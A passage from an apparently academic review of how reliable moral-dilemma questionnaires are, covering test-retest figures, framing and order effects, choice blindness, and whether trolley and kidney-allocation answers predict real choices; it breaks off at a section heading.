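This calculation assumes that the common attribute is the only stable influence on the answers. Ruth might also have a lasting opinion about babies that is unrelated to her opinion about sharks. Because Helzer's participants saw the same five dilemmas twice, opinions like that would have raised the correlation too. If the dilemmas had nothing in common, averaging would not have raised the correlation, and single answers would also have correlated .66. The correlation for their single answers is therefore probably between .28 and .66. By the same reasoning, if Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had averaged their six dilemmas, the correlation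 would have been between .66 and .92.

Helzer's participants probably gave less stable answers than those in the other study. The yes-or-no format may be part of the reason, since a slight change in someone's view can reverse their answer.

Longer batteries are more reliable, as the formula predicts. Over one month, Luke and Gawronski found test-retest correlations of .81 for C, the CNI model's measure of sensitivity to consequences, and .84 for N, its measure of sensitivity to norms. The model was first published with 24 dilemmas. According to *To kill or not to kill*, a review of dilemma measures, Körner and colleagues later expanded the set to 48 to better suit research on individual differences. Doubling the length of a scale with a reliability of .70 would raise its reliability to about .82.

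### The questionnaires

The same arithmetic helps in interpreting two conflicting estimates of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire's retest reliability. Graham and colleagues gave it to 123 students twice, on average 37 days apart, and found retest correlations from .68 for fairness to .82 for purity. Curry and colleagues tested 137 American adults about a month apart and found correlations from .46 for fairness to .75 for purity. The questionnaire would be respectably reliable if the first estimates were right, but parts of it would be nearly useless if the second were.

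But the lower figures cover only the agree-or-disagree statements, which are three of the six items behind each foundation score. Doubling the number of items would raise .46 to .63 and .75 to .86, fairly close to what Graham and colleagues found. Curry and colleagues' figures for the other three items, the relevance questions, were between .70 and .80.

Curry and colleagues describe their figures as corrected for attenuation, and a corrected correlation shouldn't depend on how many items a scale has. But all their figures for the questionnaire are within .04 of the same scale's alpha, which suggests that they still include measurement error. The figure of .46 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how stable people's concern for fairness is.

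On the website of his book *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt defended his theory against a study that compared two-item measures of moral foundations with a 23-item measure of political ideology. He argued that ideology would look more stable because it was measured with more items, even if people's moral foundations and their politics were equally lasting. If single items of both kinds had a reliability of .20, two items would have a reliability of .33 and 23 items would have a reliability of .85. Haidt and his colleagues had concluded that the shortest version of the whole questionnaire they could endorse had 20 items.

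More items cannot fix everything, though. If Ruth is in a generous mood on the day of the test, the mood may affect all her answers, and forty answers will contain it just as two would. Suppose that the attribute contributes a variance of 4 to people's average scores, the mood of the day contributes 1, and each item has an error variance of 10. With forty items, the errors shrink to 10 / 40 = 0.25. Alpha counts the mood as part of what the test measures, because it makes the items agree:

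alpha = (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 0.25) = .95

test-retest correlation = 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.25) = .76

Even an infinitely long test would only reach .80. Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*, found a similar gap between internal consistency and stability in real data. Implicit measures, which infer attitudes from how people perform on a task, had an average correlation of .54 over time. Measures that asked people directly had .75, although the two kinds were about equally consistent internally. A developer can therefore learn very little from a moral battery's alpha of .95 about whether it would give the same score next month. Testing people in more sittings would reduce the effect of their moods on the score.

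### Are dilemmas worse than other moral questions?

Dilemmas are supposed to be hard, so people may waver over them more than over other moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their average of .66 with published figures for other moral measures, which ranged from .44 for an interview in Kohlberg's tradition to .82 for the purity scale, and concluded that dilemmas did not stand out. The comparison puts dilemmas at a disadvantage because it sets single answers beside scores that combine several.

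Rehren also made a fairer comparison, using single statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that 127 people had answered three times for Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith. Averaged within each foundation, the correlations between earlier and later answers were .73 to .83 over one year and .68 to .73 over two and a half years. People crossed the midpoint of the scale in 10 to 15 per cent of cases over the shorter gap and 13 to 20 per cent over the longer one. So answers to the dilemmas changed about as much in a week as answers to general statements did in a year or more.

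How badly this reflects on dilemmas depends on why answers change. If opinions drift, a week should produce far less change than a year, so dilemmas that change as much in a week as statements do in a year must be very unstable. If most of the change is random error, as the third sitting suggests, the length of the gap matters much less, and the statements may only be a bit easier to answer consistently. The two groups also used different rating scales. The evidence supports only a modest disadvantage for dilemmas.

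People may give steadier answers to moral questions they already care about. Luttrell and Togans (2021) analysed five longitudinal studies covering 19 topics and found that attitudes were more stable when people said they were based on morality. This held after controlling for how certain people were and how important they considered the topic, although the strength of the effect varied by topic. Few people already have an attitude about a dilemma such as whether to divert gas from one room to another. A battery that asked about issues on which respondents had moral convictions might get steadier answers, but it would also be closer to an opinion poll.

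### Kidney patients, up to twenty times

Two or three sittings are too few to show whether a particular person is reliable on a particular item. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated items many more times, using choices between kidney patients, as in Ruth's battery. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were random, but six were repeated in every session. In the second and larger study, these six appeared twice per session, so a participant could see each one twenty times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to spot.

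Their measure was response stability, the share of presentations on which a person gives their own more frequent answer. On the three easy pairs in the second study, where nearly everybody agreed, it was between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent. On the three contested pairs it was 85.8, 86.4 and 87.9 per cent. The first study had only one pair that really divided people, and stability on it was 89.7 per cent. People thus gave their less usual answer to contested pairs between 10 and 14 per cent of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent, which is wider than these figures imply.)

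Responses to one pair of patients show why disagreement between people and inconsistency within a person need separate measures. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours, but was obese, had waited three years and had no dependents. Participants chose the first patient 52.9 per cent of the time, so a poll would show a nearly even split. But average response stability was 86.4 per cent, so most individuals had a clear favourite, though they differed on which patient it was.

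People also varied widely around the average, from those who never wavered to those who chose each patient half the time. Only five of the 52 participants analysed in the second study were perfectly stable on all six pairs. The scale overstates the stability of people who waver. Its minimum is 50 per cent, but someone who flipped a coin every time would score about 59 per cent on average over twenty presentations, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance.

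Boerstler and colleagues looked for reasons why people changed their answers. Haste doesn't seem to be one, since people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For the pair just described, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. Slips of the mouse probably explain little, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back in less than 2 per cent of cases. The number of features on which the patients differed doesn't explain the changes either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five and still had a stability of 99 per cent.

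The best predictor of response stability was how far apart the two patients were in a Bradley-Terry model fitted to each participant's choices. On the contested pairs, this gap correlated .43 with stability. The result is slightly circular, because each participant's fitted weights depended partly on their answers to these same pairs, and splitting evenly on a pair moves the model's estimates for the two patients closer together. But most of the choices came from other pairs, and participants took longer to give their unusual answers, as one would expect if these were close decisions. Difficulty is therefore a plausible explanation.

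The sample was also unusual, because the researchers recruited 82 people for the second study and kept only the 52 who made at least 300 choices. People willing to make that many choices may answer more consistently than most, and some of them must have recognised the pairs after seeing each one a dozen times.

### How a fixed priority produces changed answers

Ruth's picks can vary without any change in her priorities, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as fixed weights. With her weight of 0.1 per life-year, two otherwise identical patients have to differ by about 22 life-years before she picks the same one nine times in ten.

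Let p be the probability that she picks patient A. If p stays the same and each pick is independent of the last, she can contradict herself on two occasions in two ways. She picks A and then B with probability p × (1 − p), or B and then A with the same probability. So:

probability that two answers disagree = 2p(1 − p)

When p is .9, she gives her less common answer 10 per cent of the time, but her two answers disagree 18 per cent of the time. The disagreement rate is almost double because she can give the less common answer on either occasion.

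A reversal rate and a minority-answer rate of the same size do not indicate the same amount of instability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reported reversals in 14 per cent of cases in their trolley study, and Boerstler and colleagues found minority answers in about 14 per cent of presentations of the evenly split kidney pair. Given how much the kidney study's participants differed from one another, a person's answers to two presentations of that pair would differ roughly 20 per cent of the time. If everyone in the trolley study were equally likely to give a minority answer, reversals of 14 per cent would mean minority answers of only about 8 per cent. The trolley ratings also had a neutral midpoint, so a wavering participant could move to it without being counted as having reversed.

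Under the formula, a person's answers change most often when the two patients' scores are close. In the pair where patient B has three dependents, Ruth picks B with a probability of .62, so two of her answers would differ 47 per cent of the time. In a pair where the scores differ by 5, they would differ about 1 per cent of the time. The same respondent, with the same weights, could therefore look almost perfectly reliable in one battery and very unreliable in another, depending on which patients the researcher included. A statement such as "people change 15 per cent of their moral judgements" is hard to interpret without knowing which items were used.

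Ruth's weights could also change. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. With one type of model, those trained on two sessions by the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs. As a baseline, the researchers applied a rigid rule to the same pairs. Such a rule might always favour whoever has waited longest and move to the next feature only in a tie. Models trained on different sessions of the rule's choices agreed about 88 per cent of the time. The researchers took the gap as evidence that real participants change how they decide from session to session.

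That conclusion doesn't follow, because the rule's choices contain no noise. A participant with fixed weights who wavers on close calls would also produce sessions that differ by more than the rule's do. A fairer baseline would simulate people with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise. The rule-based baseline is still useful because it shows that sixty choices are too few to learn a person's rule exactly, since even a perfectly consistent respondent yields models that disagree on 12 per cent of pairs.

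In the same analysis, models of different people agreed on about 74 per cent of pairs, only slightly less than the 80 per cent for models of one person's separate sessions, which surprised Boerstler and colleagues. The gap was probably small partly because they trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, but trained the models of one person on a single session each, which left much more estimation error. The true gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others is likely to be larger than six points.

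A better test of whether priorities change would compare how often people contradict themselves within a session and across sessions. Ruth should contradict herself more often over two weeks than in one afternoon if her weights drift, and equally often if they are fixed. Researchers can make this comparison by presenting each pair twice per session. The result matters to anyone who plans to treat the weights as a lasting feature of a person.

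### Ranking people and predicting an answer

A test-retest correlation describes how closely people keep their rank order from one sitting to the next. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .66 means that about 73 per cent of people in the top half at the first sitting will be in the top half at the second. For the .84 that Luke and Gawronski found for N, it is about 82 per cent. That is good enough for studying whether high scorers behave differently from low scorers, but less reliable for a hospital that wants to decide which of two people respects rules.

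The same correlation can stay high even when many answers change, as long as everyone's scores shift by a similar amount. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, reports that people are less sensitive to norms when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable. If a researcher asked what is acceptable at the first sitting and what people would do at the second, everyone's sensitivity to norms (N) might fall by a similar amount. People would keep the same rank order, but a system trained on the earlier answers would predict too many refusals.

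Response stability has the opposite limitation. It indicates how well one could predict Ruth's next answer to that pair, but not whether the pair helps to rank people. Nearly everyone is 99 per cent stable on the easy kidney pairs and gives the same answer to them, so a battery of these pairs would have excellent response stability but fail to distinguish Ruth from Sam.

More items improve the ranking and make Ruth's estimated weights more precise, which helps predict her answers to pairs she has never seen. But they can't make a close call predictable. In the pair with three dependents, a system using her exact weights would predict patient B every time and be right 62 per cent of the time. Even if her priorities hadn't changed, a system that copied her one earlier answer to that pair would be right only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

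Population averages escape most of this, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out.

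## How wording, order and context change the answers

Reversals no longer cancel out when something, such as a framing effect, pushes most people in the same direction. A framing effect occurs when the wording or presentation changes the answers although the described facts stay the same.

### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known framing effect. North American students chose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read about lives saved. The first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72 per cent. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would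 die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme.

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further life makes less difference to them than the last. If the starting point is that everyone dies, saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so saving 200 for certain looks better than a one-third chance of saving 600. If the starting point is that everyone lives, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better.

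### Saving five or killing one

Wording also affects answers to trolley cases, which involve no gamble. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half their participants dilemmas phrased in terms of killing and the other half the same dilemmas in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced the answers, and participants were more willing to act when they read about saving.

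In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested the effect of changing only the end of one sentence. In the scenario, Carl can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. Although participants had just read that both things would happen, the wording had a significant effect on laypeople's ratings, but not on those of moral philosophers.

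Horvath and Wiegmann credit philosophers with an advantage because a framing effect was significant in the comparison group but not in philosophers. This is thin evidence, because a difference in significance does not establish that the groups differ. Across all five scenarios, the framing effect was not significantly smaller in philosophers, and a version of the disease problem affected both groups.

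### Order effects in philosophers

The order in which a battery presents its dilemmas can also affect the answers. Petrinovich and O'Neill found that order affected the answers in a series built around a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. The principles the philosophers endorsed also seemed to depend on the order of the cases. After one order, 62 per cent of them supported the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent after the other.

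Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two cases about a runaway boxcar, from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). One was the switch case. In the other, the only way to save the five was to push a hiker in front of the boxcar or to drop someone onto the track through a trapdoor, depending on the version.

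| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The rating of the switch case fell by a full point, from mildly good when it came first to mildly bad when it came after the push case. Apparently people judge diverting the boxcar more harshly when they have just condemned pushing a man to his death. The share who rated the push and switch cases exactly the same was 24 per cent when the switch case came first and 45 per cent when it came second.

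The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond to other versions or descriptions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering each question. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order effects were no smaller. Familiarity with trolley problems, self-reported expertise and a stable prior opinion did not reduce the order effects either. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases equally when the switch case came first and 56 per cent when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The difference in order effects between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the figures don't show that specialists are worse, but they make it hard to believe that specialising helps much.

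The philosophers did no better on disease-type problems. In the first one they saw, 79 per cent took the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32 per cent when they mentioned lives saved, compared with 83 and 43 per cent of the other academics. Of the philosophers, 62 per cent said they already knew about framing effects. But nobody told them that these items tested for one, so a blunter warning might work better than the invitation to reflect did.

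A 2012 finding that the order of the cases affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect did not hold up in a later test, where 59 per cent endorsed it after one order and 62 per cent after the other. The evidence that order changes judgements about cases is much stronger than the evidence that it changes the principles people say they hold.

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the answers to the disease problem may be rational, because people might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact. They also gave everyone a second problem with the opposite wording, and people's answers moved towards the ones they had given to the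 first. If each wording carried its own information, the second problem should have produced the same gap between wordings as the first. This second argument is weaker than it looks, since someone could read the numbers Mandel's way and still want to be consistent with her previous answer.

### How many judgements does a frame change?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used framing effects to argue that we should not trust moral intuitions without supporting arguments. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that this depends on how often framing changes a judgement. In one experiment she discusses, participants judged a man who lies about a defect to sell his car. When they considered the lie to a stranger first and the lie to a friend last, 88 per cent thought that lying to the friend was worse. In the opposite order, 66 per cent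 did. Demaree-Cotton subtracts one figure from the other to infer that the order determined 22 per cent of the judgements and that the other 78 per cent would have stayed the same. Averaging over the significant effects she collected, she estimates that about 80 per cent of judgements would stay the same under a different framing. She thinks this may well make moral intuitions reliable enough to trust until there is reason not to.

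Sinnott-Armstrong and his colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not show how likely it is that a frame determined a particular person's judgement (*Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021). They had already criticised a similar estimate by the philosopher Joshua May in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019).

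In the car example, suppose that 34 per cent of people would switch from "worse" to "not worse" under the second order, and that 12 per cent would switch the other way. The group figures would still be 88 and 66 per cent, but 46 per cent of people would have changed their answer. Subtracting one figure from the other gives only the smallest possible share, 22 per cent. If the figures were 60 and 40 per cent, between 20 and 100 per cent of people could have changed their answer. Demaree-Cotton's estimate assumes that no one switches in the opposite direction to the one the wording encourages. That may be roughly true of "save" and "kill", but comparing two groups can't confirm it.

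The 2021 meta-analysis pools 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, in which the options mentioned either good outcomes, such as lives saved, or the equivalent bad ones. When different people saw the two versions, the average effect of the wording was 0.50 standard deviations. The results also showed signs of publication bias, including a suspicious cluster that only just reached statistical significance. Correcting for this bias reduced the average effect to 0.22.

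The two sides' estimates of the effect's size are closer than they sound. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split overall, an effect of 0.50 means that about 60 per cent agree under one wording and 40 per cent under the other. This 20-point gap matches Demaree-Cotton's average. The corrected effect corresponds to about 54 and 46 per cent. The two sides still disagree about how much unreliability is too much, and McDonald and colleagues accept that science alone cannot settle this because it depends on what is at stake.

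The two reviews also cover rather different questions. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because it asks which programme people favour, not what is morally right. In the meta-analysis, 207 of the 243 effects sorted by scenario came from the disease problem and its variants. The average effect was 0.55 for the original problem, about 0.53 for its variants, and 0.46 for everything except the original. By a rough calculation, the 36 effects from other scenarios averaged only about 0.3, even before any correction for publication bias. Positive and negative wording will probably cause less trouble in a kidney battery than the disease problem suggests.

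### Same average, different ranking

We cannot tell from a shift in the average score whether one person still scores higher than another. Suppose a change of wording raises scores by half a standard deviation on average, with no random error. If everyone's score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But the average would rise just as much if scores rose by 2.5 standard deviations for a fifth of people and did not change for the rest, and that could alter the ranking.

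Let s be the standard deviation of people's shifts, measured in standard deviations of the underlying priority. If each wording accounts for half of a person's shift, and if the shifts are unrelated to the priority, then:

correlation between scores under the two wordings = (1 − s²/4) / (1 + s²/4)

When everyone moves equally, s is 0 and the correlation is 1. When only a fifth of people move, s is 1 and the correlation is .60. Two studies could therefore report the same framing effect even though the wording left the ranking unchanged in one and changed it greatly in the other. Demaree-Cotton notes a similar ambiguity in her 20 per cent figure, which could mean that everyone's judgement depends on the frame a fifth of the time, or that the judgements of a fifth of people always do. She suspects the truth lies somewhere in between.

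Even a uniform shift makes individual answers harder to predict. If rewording an item raises Ruth's probability of picking a patient from .40 to .60, it has the same effect, at her weight of 0.1 per life-year, as giving that patient eight more years to live.

To find out whose answers shift, researchers have to give the same people both wordings (a within-subject design). McDonald and colleagues, following Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, recommend more of these studies. Only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis contributed one. The average effect in these studies was 0.67, but this is in different units from the 0.50, so it does not mean that the effect is stronger within a person.

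If a study shows people both wordings in one sitting, they may notice that only the wording has changed or stick to their first answer, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants partly did. Leaving a week between the wordings reduces this problem, but people are somewhat inconsistent across sittings even when the wording stays the same. A good study would therefore give a control group the same wording twice. If scores correlated .66 across sittings in both groups, the new wording would have left people's ranking intact, however much it changed the average score. If the correlation were .66 with the same wording and .45 with a new one, part of the score would reflect how each person reacts to the wording.

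### Answering in a foreign language

Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people make more utilitarian choices when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. They suggested that a foreign language arouses less emotion, so people rely more on weighing harms and benefits. In a small meta-analysis, Geipel and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.52 standard deviations for the footbridge case but only 0.11 for the switch case.

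Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021), in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, tested the claim in two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans published beforehand. In the first, 64 native German speakers read eight dilemmas in either German or English and judged each in all four versions that the CNI model requires. Those who read them in English accepted slightly fewer sacrifices. For example, 4 per cent of them would push the man off the footbridge, compared with 17 per cent of those who read the case in German, although this difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 505 participants judged four dilemmas each. This time the English readers made slightly more utilitarian choices, but again the overall difference was not significant. Only the dilemma about torturing a kidnapper showed the predicted effect, with 72 per cent accepting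 torture in English and 54 per cent in German.

The CNI model's results were inconclusive. Sensitivity to consequences was lower in English in the first experiment, but not significantly. It was significantly higher in English in the second, but the model fitted those data poorly. Sensitivity to norms did not differ significantly in either experiment.

The first experiment was small but the second was not, and their results conflict with each other and with the original claim. A later meta-analysis of 38 studies by Circi and colleagues may explain part of the conflict. The overall effect was small (0.22), but it was larger for dissimilar languages (0.30) and close to zero for similar ones such as German and English (0.06). Proficiency made no difference in the same meta-analysis, and Nadarevic and colleagues point out that nobody has a good theory of why similarity should matter when proficiency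 does not.

People answering in a foreign language may also sometimes misunderstand the text and guess. This could explain why, in some earlier studies, they were less sensitive to both consequences and norms. Guessing would make their scores less reliable without making them more utilitarian, and a researcher who ranked native and non-native speakers together would partly be ranking them by how well they read.

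### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall and colleagues showed in 2012 that people may not notice when a moral answer is not their own, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Participants filled in a paper survey of moral opinions, and the researchers then secretly reversed the meaning of two of their answers. When participants went back over the survey with the experimenter, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had marked moments earlier.

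These people may still have had real opinions. A person who sees an answer on her own form has little reason to suspect a trick, and may trust the form over her memory. The experiment also doesn't show how they would have answered if someone had simply asked them again.

Choice blindness undermines an obvious way of checking a score, which is to ask the person whether it sounds right. If a researcher tells Ruth that she gives priority to life-years, she might agree and explain why. Her agreement may not confirm the score, because she might have explained the opposite result just as fluently. A safer check would be to ask her to judge new cases.

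### When an answer should change

Sometimes a respondent should change her answer, for instance when the soldiers in the war dilemma are volunteers instead of conscripts. Demaree-Cotton notes that calling something a "frame" assumes it is morally irrelevant. That assumption is easy to accept for "200 saved" and "400 dead", at least if the numbers are exact.

In a 2008 study by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 65 per cent of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley when the person at the switch was "you", and 90 per cent when it was "John". Sinnott-Armstrong treats this as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because a respondent knows a good deal about her own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards, but nothing about John's. There may be no real difference to explain, since Horvath and Wiegmann tested a similar change of perspective in a large sample and found no significant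 effect in either philosophers or laypeople.

Order effects are also hard to interpret. A person who judges the switch case more harshly after seeing the footbridge case may have noticed a similarity she had overlooked, so her harsher judgment could be an improvement. But everyone has seen both cases by the end, so order alone doesn't justify different final verdicts. Researchers could let participants revise both answers after seeing both cases. If the order effect disappeared, the revised answers would be better to score.

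The damage to a battery of kidney dilemmas depends on how the answers change and how the score is used. Suppose that rewording "will survive" as "will not die" changes the answers. If everyone shifts equally, researchers can still rank individuals, but they have to mention the wording when they report how much the public values life-years. If some people shift much more than others, the score partly measures suggestibility, which counts against reading it as a moral priority. Researchers face a trade-off over item order for the same reason. Shuffling the items separately for each person stops any one order from biasing the average, but it adds noise to comparisons between individuals because they answered in different orders.

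Changing relevant details also tests the score, because Ruth's answers should respond to them. If her score indicates that dependents matter to her, adding two young children to a patient's description should make her more likely to pick that patient. A battery on which her answers never changed would be stable but useless, because it couldn't show which details matter to her.

Some changes in respondents' answers can be counted for or against a battery only by taking a moral position. Suppose that respondents become less willing to give a patient a kidney after reading that his own drinking caused the disease. This is a sensible response to a relevant fact if what patients deserve should matter, but a bias if patients should have equal chances. A researcher who treats the shift as measurement error has sided with the second view, even if she didn't mean to.

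## Whether dilemma answers predict what people do

Diverting an imaginary trolley harms nobody, so a respondent's answer may not match what they would do in a real dilemma. Several teams have therefore given people dilemmas with victims who were real, or whom participants could believe were real. They can then check whether people as a group act as they say they would, and whether those who accept the most sacrifices in hypothetical dilemmas are also the most willing to actually make one.

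### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice as the potential victims because humans would have had to consent, and a volunteer is not the innocent bystander the dilemma requires. Their participants, students at Ghent University, first rated how appropriate the sacrifice was in each of ten hypothetical dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually got a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said whether they would press the button.

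Students who faced real mice pressed the button more often (84 per cent) than students who imagined the situation (66 per cent). Scores on the battery predicted the imagined choice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no association), but their association with the real choice was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.35). Psychopathy scores correlated .24 with the battery but also did not predict who pressed the button.

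The battery did predict how people experienced the decision. High scorers doubted it less (r ≈ −.23) and felt less uncomfortable (r ≈ −.32), and those who pressed the button did so sooner (r ≈ −.19). These correlations are derived from the reported statistics. Bostyn and his colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas are valuable for understanding moral thinking but have "little predictive value for actual behavior".

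### How much can one act show?

Each student made the real choice only once, and a single choice is a poor measure of a person's disposition. If a student would press the button to spare the five mice nine times out of ten, there is still a one in ten chance that the researchers would record her as someone who refuses.

The attenuation formula shows how much this matters. The battery had an alpha of .86. Nobody knows the reliability of the button press, but the lower estimate for a single yes-or-no answer to a sacrificial dilemma was .28, and it will do as an illustration:

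highest observable correlation = √(.86 × .28) = .49

If the underlying correlation were .30, the observed one would be about .15. Bostyn and Roets (2019), replying to critics in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, calculate that the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about that size, so it would have missed a modest link about one time in five.

The estimate is also imprecise. By Bostyn and Roets's conversion, an odds ratio of 1.35 corresponds to a correlation of about .08, and sampling error means the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.11 to .27. Correcting the upper end for unreliability gives .55, which would be a substantial link between moral attitudes and conduct. But anyone predicting a single act has to use the uncorrected correlation, which is .27 at most.

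The lopsided result makes prediction harder still. Even if a normally distributed attribute fully determined who pressed, a perfect measure of that attribute would correlate only about .66 with a choice that splits 84 to 16, because a yes-or-no record discards how strongly each person leaned.

A longer battery would hardly help, since even a perfectly reliable one would raise the ceiling on the correlation only from .49 to .53. Observing five comparable acts per person would raise it to about .75. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, many studies of dilemmas and behaviour have relied on a single observation of each, so their mixed results are not surprising.

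### The published objections

Evans and Brandt (2019) objected in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior* that one significant result and one non-significant result do not establish a difference. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant (p = .32). On average across the real and imagined choices, the battery predicted what people chose (odds ratio = 1.68).

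Bostyn and Roets accepted that their experiment could not settle whether the two associations differ, since it had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. But they objected to the average, arguing that a drug company could make a useless drug look effective by pooling patients who took it with patients who had received radiotherapy. Their objection seems right, so neither the average nor the original analysis can settle whether the battery predicts real choices.

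Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, noticed that the students had rated both how appropriate it was to make the sacrifice in each dilemma and how appropriate it was to refuse. The difference between the two ratings came closer to predicting the real choice (odds ratio = 1.56, p = .077). Bostyn and Roets replied that subtracting the ratings assumes they vary equally, which they do not, and that the link would be too small to be useful anyway.

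Colman, Gold and Pulford raised the separate problem that participants may have seen through the deception. On average, the students said they had been 55 per cent certain that no shock would come. They gave this figure after the timer had run out without a shock, so hindsight probably inflated it. Only 12 claimed complete certainty, and the results were the same without the sceptics. Still, these figures suggest that many students had some suspicion, and a student who suspects a trick can press the button with a fairly clear conscience.

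Another difference is that in the battery participants judged whether a sacrifice was appropriate, while in the laboratory they had to decide whether to make one. People can think an act is permissible and still not do it, so some of the gap may be unrelated to whether the victims were real.

### Meals for children

Gold, Colman and Pulford had already run a trolley experiment without deception, reported in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (2014). Children in a Ugandan orphanage stood to lose a meal that the researchers had set aside for them. Some participants could click a switch so that one child instead of five would lose a meal, while others only said what they would do. The table compares the results with those of the mouse experiment.

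| Experiment | Said they would make the sacrifice | Made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

People were more willing to sacrifice a real mouse than a hypothetical one, but less willing to take a meal from a real child than from a hypothetical one. To predict behaviour from the hypothetical answers, a researcher would have to add 18 percentage points for the mouse and, for the meal, subtract 11 for the British and 24 for the Chinese. The hypothetical answers correctly showed that the British were more willing than the Chinese to take the meal, but the difference was 18 points in those answers and 31 in actual behaviour.

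Bostyn and Roets point out that the students in their experiment believed they were hurting an animal in front of them. Participants in the study by Gold and her colleagues took away meals that only the experiment would have provided, from children on another continent, several weeks before the meals were due. These differences could well matter, but they don't obviously explain why the gap between real and imaginary decisions changed direction. If distance makes a real decision feel more like an imaginary one, the gap should shrink rather than reverse.

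Personal gain can widen the gap between hypothetical answers and behaviour. In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), people chose between making money and sparing someone else pain, and they were more willing to let the other person suffer when the choice was real. As the researchers added context to the hypothetical version, answers gradually moved closer to real behaviour. Part of the gap may therefore come from sparse descriptions that leave respondents to imagine the details. A battery could use fuller descriptions, though this would somewhat reduce experimental control.

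In a later experiment with the same orphanage, *Do as I say, don't do as I do* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2015) compared the switch with a version of the footbridge case, in which participants could save five meals by dragging a photograph of one child into the path of the threat. More people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photograph, but the numbers who actually clicked and who actually dragged did not differ significantly.

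This may weaken Plunkett and Greene's argument that trolley dilemmas are most useful for the contrast between cases. They think the contrast arises because the push sets off a stronger emotional response, and that it reveals processes nearly everyone shares. They compare criticising the dilemmas for failing to predict individuals' behaviour to criticising a visual illusion for failing to measure eyesight. If the contrast appears in people's judgments but not in their actions, it may reveal less about action than Plunkett and Greene hope. However, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of no difference, and dragging a photograph is much less upsetting than pushing a man to his death.

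### Real shocks

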